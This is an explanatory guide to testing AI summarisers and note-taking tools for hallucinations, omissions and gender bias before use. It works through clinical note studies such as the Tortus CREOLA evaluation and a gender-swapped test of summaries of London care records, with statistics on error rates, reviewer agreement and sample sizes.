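# Testing AI summarisers and other text-generating tools for accuracy and bias before use

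## What has to be tested, and what a test can show

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to generate text in response to a prompt. Hospitals, councils, courts and immigration offices now use tools built on LLMs to summarise records and draft documents used to make decisions about people. A doctor may read a half-page summary instead of forty pages of notes, and a caseworker may read a summary of an interview before deciding a claim. If the summary is wrong, the decision may be wrong too, and the person affected will often have no way of knowing why. The purpose of testing a tool before use is to estimate how often this will happen, and to whom.

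Several organisations usually share the work. The developer trains the model, the vendor sells a tool built on it, and the deployer uses the tool. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. OpenAI developed the model, GPT-4. Epic Systems, which makes the group's electronic patient record system, was the vendor of a summariser built into that system. The hospital group was the prospective deployer, and in August and September 2024 ten of its doctors tried the summariser on recent patient records in a test environment.

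### How a model produces a summary

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes in the prompt, which for a summariser contains an instruction and the patient's record, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. The record influences the probabilities, usually strongly, but no step checks a finished sentence against the record. A phrase that is common in similar notes can therefore appear in the summary even when this patient's notes don't support it.

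A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the most likely one. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives a formula in which a token with score y has a probability proportional to e^(y/T), where T is the temperature. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, the same scores give 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%.

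Developers make choices at every stage of building a model. They choose, filter, label and mix the text from which it learns, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or ratings to shape how it behaves. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a deliberate use of fine-tuning, in which an automatic detector marks unsupported statements in summaries of hospital stays, the model revises them, and further training teaches it to prefer the faithful version. A developer who rewarded confident, readable prose instead would get more of that. Outsiders can seldom trace an output back to such choices, because few developers publish their training data.

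Whoever builds the tool then chooses a model, a prompt, the settings and the surrounding software, all of which can matter a great deal. The San Diego summariser could handle only 8,192 tokens, input and output together, so long notes crowded out other notes. The doctors' comments mentioned this limit 27 times. It came from the underlying model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models can take in far more text. The tool also had one built-in prompt that it used everywhere. Kahl and colleagues think this probably caused some of the gaps in its summaries, since emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things in a chart.

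### Hallucination, omission and faithfulness

An invented care note of six sentences will serve to fix the terms.

> Mrs Hale is 84 and lives alone. She walks with a frame and fell twice in February. She takes warfarin, which thins the blood. She washes and dresses herself but can no longer cook safely. Her daughter visits on Sundays. She does not want to move into a care home.

Here are two flawed summaries of it.

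> Summary A: Mrs Hale, 84, lives alone, walks with a frame and fell twice in February, breaking her wrist. She takes warfarin and can no longer cook safely. Her daughter visits daily. She does not want to move into a care home.

> Summary B: Mrs Hale, 84, lives alone and walks with a frame. She washes and dresses herself, and her daughter visits on Sundays.

A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source does not support. Summary A contains two. The broken wrist is invented, and the daily visits distort something the note does record. A council officer who believed in the daily visits might well cut the hours of paid care. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination across several kinds of task, classes an unsupported statement in a summary as hallucinated even if it is true, so the statement about the wrist would count even if Mrs Hale had broken it. *A comprehensive taxonomy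 of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates unsupported statements of this kind from errors about the world at large, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the internet.

Faithfulness is the degree to which everything in a summary has support in its source. Summary B is perfectly faithful, but it is the more dangerous of the two because it leaves out the falls, the warfarin (a fall on a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding) and the fact that she cannot cook. These are omissions, meaning things that mattered in the source and are missing from the output. Published studies differ on whether omissions count as hallucinations. *HAD* (2025) counts them, but only for tasks that call for a complete account of the source. A reader comparing two published "hallucination rates" therefore has to check what each one includes.

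The unit of counting needs the same care, because it changes the error rate. Summary A has errors in two of its four sentences and two of its nine separate claims. A vendor could truthfully report an error rate of 100% by counting summaries, 50% by counting sentences or 22% by counting claims.

The San Diego doctors commented on 147 summaries, complaining of missing information 46 times and of hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One of those five errors confused moderate with severe narrowing of a heart valve (the paper's text and table disagree about which one the patient had). The doctors chose what to comment on, so these counts are not proper error rates, but the imbalance is large. It matters for human review, which requires a person to check the output or read the source before acting. A reviewer who doubts the broken wrist can search the note for it, but nothing in Summary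 B would prompt a search for the warfarin. The only sure way to discover that omission is to read the note, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### Two meanings of bias

One form of bias is making more errors about one group than another, for example hallucinating in 4% of summaries about men and 8% of those about women. Measuring this requires knowing who belongs to which group, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that most institutions running such comparisons lack complete records. Some never collected the data, and some people decline to give it. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean a better tool, because a vendor can close the gap by making the tool worse for everybody.

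Bias in emphasis or wording is harder to catch. Suppose the tool produced Summary B for Mrs Hale, but for a Mr Hale with an otherwise identical note it opened with the two falls and the unsafe cooking. Both summaries could be faithful to their notes, yet Mr Hale would be more likely to get help. The wording might also differ, with one summary saying "prefers to stay at home" and the other "refuses residential care". Checking each summary against its source would reveal little of this bias. A counterfactual test can reveal it. The tester runs the same text through the tool twice, changing only one personal attribute, such as gender, and compares the outputs.

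A San Diego doctor similarly wondered whether a model tended to overlook symptoms that affect women. Its summary had left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual condition, even though her medication for it had changed. The model might have this bias, but it also left out many other things, and one omission isn't enough to tell whether it is biased or just tends to miss details.

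### No answer key, and no fixed answer

A summary can't be marked against a single answer key, because competent people disagree about what belongs in it. *HighRES* (2019) had ten people highlight the important parts of news articles, and their combined highlights covered on average 38% of each article, far more than any short summary could hold. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 13 models for summaries of between 10 and 200 words and tracked which questions about the source a reader could still answer as the summaries got shorter. The models' priorities only weakly matched importance ratings from 18 experts in the relevant fields.

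Preferences can also conflict. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians agreed that a summary was free of superfluous material in 92% of cases when a clinician had written it and in 41% when an AI had. But they rated the AI summaries better at avoiding important omissions. Which summary is better depends on who will read it and for what. I'd argue that someone therefore has to write down, before testing, what an acceptable summary of each test record must contain. Graders, whether people or a second language model, can then mark summaries against that list.

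The output also varies from run to run. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* had each of its 13 models summarise each document five times at a low temperature of 0.3. It measured how far the runs agreed on which facts to include, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was about 0.80 for abstracts of medical trials and about 0.75 for the other material, so some facts appeared in only some of the summaries. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains that computer hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change one token and therefore the text on which every later token is based. A tester therefore learns more by running each record several times, at the temperature that the finished tool will use.

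### Testing the model, testing the tool

Deployers have reason to be cautious about relying on the scores developers publish for their models. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a product may share a model's tendency but show it at a different rate from the one testers measured. The rate can get worse, as when a token limit hides half the notes from the model, or improve, if the vendor adds a check that blocks unsupported sentences. San Diego could not have learned from GPT-4's score on short texts how often its own long notes would exceed the 8,192-token limit, or what Epic's fixed prompt would leave out. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which comes from general AI research, similarly recommends evaluating the whole system, with its instructions and built-in tools, on the work it will actually do.

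A test, in the narrow sense, runs the tool on chosen cases before any decision depends on the output, as the San Diego exercise did. A pilot is limited use in real work, and it reveals conditions that nobody thought to test. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, family doctors used an AI tool that records a consultation and drafts the note. They had to correct nearly every summary. Quality tended to drop for phone calls, for consultations with several people in the room and for patients who switched between languages. A test that used only simple two-person recordings would miss these problems.

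In an audit, someone other than the team that built a tool examines the tool, or how it was tested, against stated criteria. The criteria in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cover both whether the team has a process for evaluating performance under real-world conditions and whether the model's performance carries over to those conditions, so a team can meet the first criterion and fail the second.

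Monitoring is measurement after a tool has gone into use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, argues that monitoring is necessary because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings and because the same input can produce different behaviour. In the report, monitoring begins when a system enters "at least partial working operation", so measurement during a pilot would count too. The boundary is blurry in practice, and it matters less than whether real decisions already depend on the output during measurement.

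### How much a number of cases can show

Suppose testers run a tool on 200 records and find hallucinations in 10 of the summaries. The observed error rate is 5%, but another 200 records would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula. For a rate p in n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. In this example, the interval is roughly 2% to 8%.

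This formula works badly for small samples. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals calculated from 100 cases contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the error rate is known exactly. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem, or a Bayesian interval. For 10 errors in 200 cases, the 95% Wilson interval is 2.7% to 9.0%.

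When a test finds no errors, a simpler rule applies, known as the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting operations without complications. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05, and for n above about 30 that rate is close to 3/n.

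| Clean cases, no errors found | True rate could still be about | Errors that would mean in 100,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases in which the grader finds no errors, and the grader may still have missed some. A single error found among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 in 1,000.

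All these figures assume that the test cases are independent, and often they aren't. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two ways of assembling 100 maths problems. The score's standard deviation from one draw of problems to the next was 2.7 percentage points with 100 different templates, and 9.2 with ten variants of each of ten templates. The likely equivalent for a summariser is a test on 100 notes from ten patients, which may give much less information than 100 independent cases would. The notes also have to resemble the real workload. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the items in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. A deployer nearly always wants the second, but the simplest reading of a score gives the first.

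Comparing groups takes larger samples still, because both error rates are uncertain and the difference between them is often small. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) give a formula in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* in which halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample. With the conventional 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real gap, telling an error rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 840 records across the two groups, and telling 5% from 6% takes about 16,300. The rule of three also applies within each group. If a test finds no errors in 3,000 cases but only 150 of them come from speakers of a particular language, the true error rate for those speakers could still be 2%.

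Counterfactual tests need fewer records because both versions come from the same text, so much of the variation between records cancels out. Miller gives a formula for the same effect when two models answer identical questions. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" isolates the tool's response to gender, but it cannot detect a disparity that arises because women's real records are longer or worse kept, and so harder to summarise.

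## Doctors checking AI-written clinical notes sentence by sentence

The most direct way to count errors in AI-written notes is to have doctors compare every sentence with the source. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this for 450 notes of medical consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, which they believe was the largest manual evaluation of its kind. All seven researchers worked for Tortus AI, a London company that sells an AI tool that records consultations and drafts the notes, and one was its chief executive.

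The method, CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI), combines error classification, harm grading, a procedure for comparing versions of a tool, and a web platform where doctors mark what they find. According to TORTUS's own research page, *Clinical AI, grounded in science* (2026), nine sites of the NHS, Britain's public health service, now use the method.

### Types of error and grades of harm

CREOLA divides hallucinations into four types, and Asgari and colleagues gave examples of each in their 2024 preprint. A fabrication is something nobody said, such as an urgent referral to the emergency department. A negation denies a relevant fact. One note had "No other significant symptoms" for a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot. A contextual error mixes up separate topics. For example, one note placed the mould in a patient's home at the workplace instead. A causality error adds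 a cause that the doctor never gave, such as chest pain that was "possibly stress related".

The framework sorts omissions by whether they concern the current problem, the patient's background (past illnesses, medication, allergies, family and social history), or the explanations and plan. One note left out the doctor's advice to call straight back if a pregnancy test was positive.

Reviewers grade an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise. This takes judgement, and some of the published examples are debatable. For instance, they graded leaving out "no allergies" as major but leaving out an exchange about coughing up blood as minor, even though the exchange is marked as important in the comment beside it.

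Major errors then get a risk score from 1 to 5 that combines likelihood and consequence, as medical device makers do. An error that could kill one patient but has a very low likelihood (under 1%) scores 2, the same as an error that causes only minor upset and has a medium likelihood (10% to 60%). The company tested each version of its tool on only 25 notes, so one faulty note amounts to 4%, and finding no errors in 25 notes can't show that the likelihood is below 1%.

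### How the doctors annotated the notes

The consultations came mainly from PriMock, a public dataset in which doctors use case cards to act out primary care appointments of about ten minutes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, set to temperature zero, wrote notes from the transcripts. The company recruited 50 doctors and paid them £5 per note. As the number of doctors grew, it replaced one-to-one training with a short online course and a questionnaire they had to answer correctly before starting.

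Two doctors checked each note against the transcript and marked any sentence that the transcript didn't support. They then went through the transcript and marked any clinically relevant sentence that was missing from the note. This second pass is more tedious, but it is needed to find omissions. The platform sped up both passes by highlighting the closest matching sentences in the other document. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements between the two doctors.

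This protocol is careful and much better than asking doctors for an overall impression, but it has some gaps. Asgari and colleagues don't report how often the two reviewers agreed, which would help in estimating how many errors both missed. (If each reviewer independently caught 70% of the errors, the pair would miss 9%.) Two of the company's employees also reviewed all the annotations and scored the harm. And because the doctors compared notes with transcripts, speech recognition mistakes in the transcripts would not have counted as errors. The results therefore describe the note-writing step, but a finished note-taker can also fail during transcription.

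### From errors per sentence to errors per note

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), or about nine omissions for every hallucination. Asgari and colleagues set the two rates side by side, but the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because the denominators differ.

The 3.45% omission rate is also low partly because its denominator covers the whole transcript, including greetings, questions and "okay", none of which belongs in a note. Dividing by only the facts that did belong there would give a higher figure. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, a 2025 study of five AI note-takers on simulated visits, used this kind of denominator. On average, 26.3% of the key clinical elements were missing or wrong, and about three-quarters of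 the errors were omissions. The products were different, so the gap between 3.45% and 26.3% is partly real, but much of it probably comes from the choice of denominator.

Reviewers graded 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (17%) as major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This is true per error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

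Doctors sign whole notes, so the error rate per note is more useful than the rate per sentence. If each sentence independently has the same chance p of containing an error, a note with n sentences has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of containing at least one. The average note had 29 sentences. At a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, a note of that length has about a 35% chance of containing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853^29). For omissions, n is the number of sentences in the transcript, which averaged 110.

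| Error | Rate per sentence | Average per note | Notes with at least one, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 1.47% | 0.42 | 35% |
| Major hallucination | 0.65% | 0.19 | 17% |
| Any omission | 3.45% | 3.8 | 98% |
| Major omission | 0.58% | 0.64 | 47% |

The averages per note are simple division, but the last column assumes that errors occur independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A rambling consultation may produce several errors in one note, and some versions of the tool were far worse than others. This clustering puts the same errors into fewer notes, so the true shares are probably lower than those in the table. Even so, a hallucination rate of 1.47% could easily mean that a quarter of all notes contain at least one hallucination.

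The pooled rates average 18 experiments of 25 notes each, so they don't describe any one product. One experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, so the totals appear to include some human errors. Most of the experiments reused the same mock consultations, so the 450 notes are not independent cases.

The location of an error also matters, especially in the plan, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). They don't give the denominator, but these figures match 40, 20 and 10 of the 191 hallucinations. If those counts are right, nearly half of the 84 major hallucinations were in the plan. Major omissions mostly concerned the current problem (55%) and the patient's background (35%).

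### Which changes helped and which did harm

The company started with its product's existing prompts and changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments. The main comparisons had these results, each based on 25 notes.

| Version | Hallucinations (major) | Omissions (major) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 9 (4) | 138 (24) |
| Structured prompt, revised | 8 (1) | 84 (10) |
| Model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 54 (25) | 235 (47) |
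| Form with fixed fields, first version | 4 | 191 (61) |
| Form with fixed fields, fourth version | 3 (2) | 54 (0) |

The first structured prompt included the warning "Every decision you take is life or death". The revised prompt replaced this with practical instructions to record every important negative finding, list each medicine with its dose and frequency, and mark a problem's status as unknown if nobody mentioned it. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10. Asgari and colleagues point out in the preprint that minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 7.

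The published article presents the fall in major hallucinations from 4 to 1 as a 75% reduction, but numbers this small are weak evidence of an improvement. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the five errors would be equally likely to come from either prompt, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 37.5% of the time. The same calculation for major omissions gives about 2%, so that improvement is probably real. Its cause is less clear because the revised prompt had both a new template and new style rules, although Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time.

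The worst result came from having the model first extract a list of separate facts from the transcript, then write the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose from 4 with the structured prompt to 25, and every other kind of error increased too. A likely explanation is that short facts lose their context (who said them, about whom, whether the doctor later ruled them out) and the model fills in what is missing when it writes the note. Few people would have predicted such a large effect, which is a good reason to retest after every change to a workflow.

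The form with fixed fields, designed to fit a common type of patient record system, improved the most. Its major omissions fell from 61 to none over four versions. But by the exact form of the rule of three, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is still compatible with a rate of up to 11% of notes. The company also picked its best versions using the same consultations it had used to refine them, which tends to make the chosen versions look better than they are. Testing them on new consultations would be fairer.

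### Did the tool beat human note-takers?

Asgari and colleagues claim to have reduced major errors below previously reported rates for human note-taking. Those rates come from one study, *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022). Five family doctors listened to 57 PriMock consultations and corrected five notes for each, four written by AI models and one by the doctor who had acted out the consultation. The doctors' notes averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. The AI notes, from models much weaker than GPT-4, averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions.

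These human figures cover errors of every severity, but Asgari and colleagues compared them with only the major errors from the revised prompt, which produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes (0.04 and 0.4 per note). With minor errors included, the revised prompt had 0.32 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, and the best version of the form had 0.12 and 2.2. Both remain below the human figures, so the claim still holds, but the revised prompt's lead on omissions shrinks from tenfold to very little.

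Both studies used PriMock, but other differences make even this comparison shaky. Moramarco and colleagues assessed only the part of the note that records the patient's own account. The Tortus reviewers counted transcript sentences, while Moramarco and colleagues' reviewers worked from the audio and counted missing medical facts. They also flagged things that the consulting doctor had reasonably inferred. When a senior clinician examined two of the human notes, one did contain errors (it had a patient's wife and children vomiting, when only one child had). The clinician found nothing wrong in the other, where the "incorrect statements" were medical conclusions that the patient hadn't spelled out.

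Asgari and colleagues' own work contains a better comparison, in which several of the company's clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts and reviewers checked them by the same method. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's and fewer omissions. The test was small, and writing from a transcript differs from writing up a patient one has just seen. It supports a more modest claim than the headline, which is that with a well-tuned prompt, GPT-4's notes had about as few hallucinations as the clinicians' but more omissions.

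Later studies disagree about whether AI or clinicians write better notes, and much of the disagreement seems to depend on what the AI had to work from. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same audio recordings of five staged visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written which, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. For a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, Federal Practitioner reported, and the gaps were especially wide for recordings with background noise or a speaker in a mask. Contracts kept the researchers from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so the study is of little use to a buyer choosing between products,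 as Ontario had to do.

AI does better when it starts from written records. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing which were written by AI. They rated the AI's summaries as about as correct as the doctors', more concise and less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, doctors reviewed 99 cases and scored the AI's one-line summaries 4.18 for accuracy and the physicians' 3.40. However, only one reviewer saw each case, and some reviewers marked more strictly than others.

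AI notes written from audio can score higher overall than clinicians' notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The AI's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6, mostly because the AI's were more thorough and better organised. But the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Nearly all these studies score the AI's raw draft. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow in Oregon, objected to this, telling Federal Practitioner that the note that matters is the one a clinician has edited. A pilot randomised trial, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, did score edited documents. Clinicians who worked with AI drafts scored highest on average for discharge summaries and referrals, followed by clinicians working alone. Unedited AI output scored lowest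 on most measures. These results are encouraging for human review, but the clinicians knew they were in a trial, so the results may not hold in routine use.

### How far expert reviewers agree

All these numbers depend on the reviewers, who disagree a lot. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) compares how three doctors marked the same notes. In one AI-written note, the first doctor found three incorrect statements, the second found five and the third found none. In another, they counted zero, three and four major omissions.

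Raw agreement can overstate how consistent reviewers are, because reviewers who approve most items will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers each approve 78% of items, they would agree on about 66% by chance. If they actually agree on 73%, kappa is only about 0.2.

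Moramarco and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale and works for more than two reviewers. It was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, both below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. They attribute the disagreement partly to human error in a hard task and partly to style, since some doctors document everything and others only the essentials. Style matters most for omissions, because reviewers judge them against their own idea of a complete note.

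*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) had the largest panel. At hospitals and general practices in Flanders, 31 clinicians each assessed the same 30 summaries of discharge letters. Agreement between pairs of reviewers had a median kappa of 0.36. For questions about content, where reviewers could call an item correct, incomplete, irrelevant or hallucinated, the equivalent figure for the whole panel was 0.22.

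Deschepper also reports an intraclass correlation, another measure of reliability, of 0.945, close to the maximum of 1. The figure is high partly because it includes questions about layout, such as whether a heading was present, to which nearly everyone answered yes. But it was still 0.908 for content alone, probably because of averaging. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single reviewer's reliability is 0.24, which was the panel's kappa for whether an item was correct, the average of 31 reviewers has a reliability of 0.91. The average of two has a reliability of only 0.39. A large panel can therefore produce a dependable average even when no member is dependable alone, but very few organisations can afford 31 doctors per note.

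Reviewers agree less when the model's instructions are vague. Deschepper's reviewers agreed least about medication, which also had the most hallucinations (7.8% of answers). The prompt included the instruction "show temporary medication", which reviewers interpreted in different ways. In one letter, the model labelled vitamin D "unchanged" although it was on the admission list and missing from the discharge list. Only some reviewers considered this a hallucination.

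Reviewers agree more readily on overall marks. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, pairs of specialists scored notes from 97 visits on 11 criteria. Agreement was high on every criterion in general medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and orthopaedics, but only moderate on six of the 11 in cardiology. Two doctors can give a note four out of five while objecting to different sentences, so high agreement on marks doesn't show that they would find the same errors.

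### What a reviewed note costs

The two first-line checks in the Tortus study cost £5 each, so £10 a note or £4,500 for all 450, not counting the senior clinicians' time. At that price, the 3,000 clean notes needed to show a major error rate below 1 in 1,000 would cost £30,000 in fees. A vendor or a large hospital group could afford that, but would have to pay it again whenever someone changed the prompt or the model. Moramarco and colleagues' method was more expensive. Five doctors each needed about 30 hours for 285 notes, which adds up to over half an hour of doctors' time per note.

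A quicker approach is to ask the doctor who saw the patient. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in California. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI note-taker for 7,545 real visits and reviewed 356 of the drafts, using a survey that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. The physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts, omissions in 18%, and errors that could cause serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%.

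These rates are far below the 35% and 98% calculated from the Tortus data, but both the tools and the methods differed. The Davis physicians relied on their memory of the visit, usually a few hours later, and had no transcript to check the draft against. They had also volunteered for the pilot and chosen which drafts to review. A quick check like this will catch a wrong drug dose but miss many small omissions, so 18% is best read as a minimum. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had a potentially serious error before editing. According to the vendor's data on 960 notes, physicians left 15% unedited.

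Asgari and colleagues think large-scale human annotation is too expensive to sustain. They expect language models to do the first round of grading, with clinicians checking a sample.

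## Gender-swapped care records: a test for bias in summaries

A doctor who checks one note against one transcript can't tell whether the tool would have described another patient differently. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for such differences using the records of older people in London. He had language models summarise each record twice, once with the person as a woman and once as a man, and compared the results. Councils in England allocate care by need, so a summary that makes a woman's needs look smaller could leave her with fewer hours of help.

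### Making 617 matched pairs

The records came from one London council and dated from 2010 to 2020. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), used the "pen portraits" in which social workers describe a person's needs at an assessment. Of 3,046 people, 2,030 had a portrait of at least 200 words. He removed near-duplicates and texts that would describe a different situation if the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. He also removed portraits of more than 500 words, because they overloaded his graphics card and data protection rules kept him from using bigger machines in the cloud.

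Llama 3, an open model from Meta, first copied each portrait with the spelling and punctuation corrected, and then produced a gender-swapped version of the corrected copy. Without the first step, only the swapped version would have had clean spelling, and that difference, rather than gender, might have affected the summaries. Software then compared the two versions, and Rickman discarded any pair that differed in the number of sentences or the number of words per sentence, ignoring gendered words such as "lady" and "gentleman". This left 617 pairs, of which 361 were originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5.

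Four open models summarised both versions of every portrait. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, while BART (Meta) and T5 (Google) date from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Each model was run at six length settings, from a 50-token limit to no limit, for a total of 29,616 summaries (617 portraits × 2 versions × 4 models × 6 settings). LSE's press release for the study, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives this as the number of pairs, but there were 14,808 pairs.

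### What equal treatment means for a text

Rickman's standard is counterfactual fairness, which he takes from a 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues. A model is fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything else unchanged. In symbols, for every possible output y:

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | A = a, X = x)

Here A is the protected attribute, X is everything else about the person, Ŷ is the model's output, and the arrow means "set to". For Mrs Hale, the invented woman in the care note above, the left side is the probability that the model produces a particular summary of her record, and the right side is the probability that it produces the same summary when the record describes Mr Hale.

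The definition compares probabilities, so a single pair of different summaries doesn't prove unfairness. Even two runs on the same text will often differ.

Kusner and colleagues had simpler outputs in mind, such as insurance premiums. Nobody can list the probability of every possible summary, so Rickman compared three measurable features of the summaries: tone, topics and individual words. He looked for inclusion bias, where summaries for men and women contain different information, and linguistic bias, where they describe the same thing in different words.

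### A measure of tone that was itself biased

To compare tone, Rickman considered three programs that score how positive a sentence is. He first ran them on the source texts. The two versions of each source differ only in gender, so a sound program should score them the same. One program, built on a small language model called DistilBERT, gave significantly different scores to the men's and women's versions, so he dropped it. Without this check, he might have mistaken that program's bias for bias in the summarisers.

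The two remaining programs, SiEBERT and Regard, showed no significant gender difference on the sources. Rickman analysed their scores with a mixed-effects regression. A summary's score also depends on how gloomy the record is, which model wrote the summary and how long it is. The regression therefore treats each score as the sum of the effects of the model, the length limit, the gender and the combination of model and gender, plus an adjustment for each record that can differ between models. This allows it to estimate how much gender changes the tone of each model's summaries, separately from the other factors.

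Gemma's summaries were more positive about women than about men on both measures. The gap was 0.042 on SiEBERT, which labels each sentence as positive (1) or not (0), so roughly four more sentences in every hundred counted as positive when the subject was a woman. On Regard, which runs from 0 to 1, the gap was only 0.007, though both gaps were statistically significant. A positive summary can make someone's difficulties look less serious, so a positive tone is no advantage here. Llama 3 showed no significant gap on either measure. T5 was slightly more positive about men on both, and BART's gaps on the two measures were in opposite directions.

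These measures are weak evidence. The correlation between them was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. Regard gave longer summaries more positive scores, while SiEBERT gave them more negative ones. SiEBERT was trained on reviews and social media posts, and no comparable program trained on care records existed. The scores suggest that Gemma's output changes with gender, but we have to look at the words to see how.

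### Counting topics

Rickman chose four themes and listed terms for each, using Llama 3 and Gemma to find candidates in the source texts and then pruning the lists by hand. Each term appeared equally often in the men's and women's versions of the sources. Any difference in how often the terms appeared in the men's and women's summaries therefore had to come from the summariser or from chance.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
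|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms, 8% more mental-health terms and 10% more terms about appearance for men than for women. It used subjective language (words such as "dirty" or "rude") almost equally for both, which suggests that the men's summaries weren't simply longer. Llama 3 showed no significant gaps. The only other significant gap was in BART, which used more subjective language about men.

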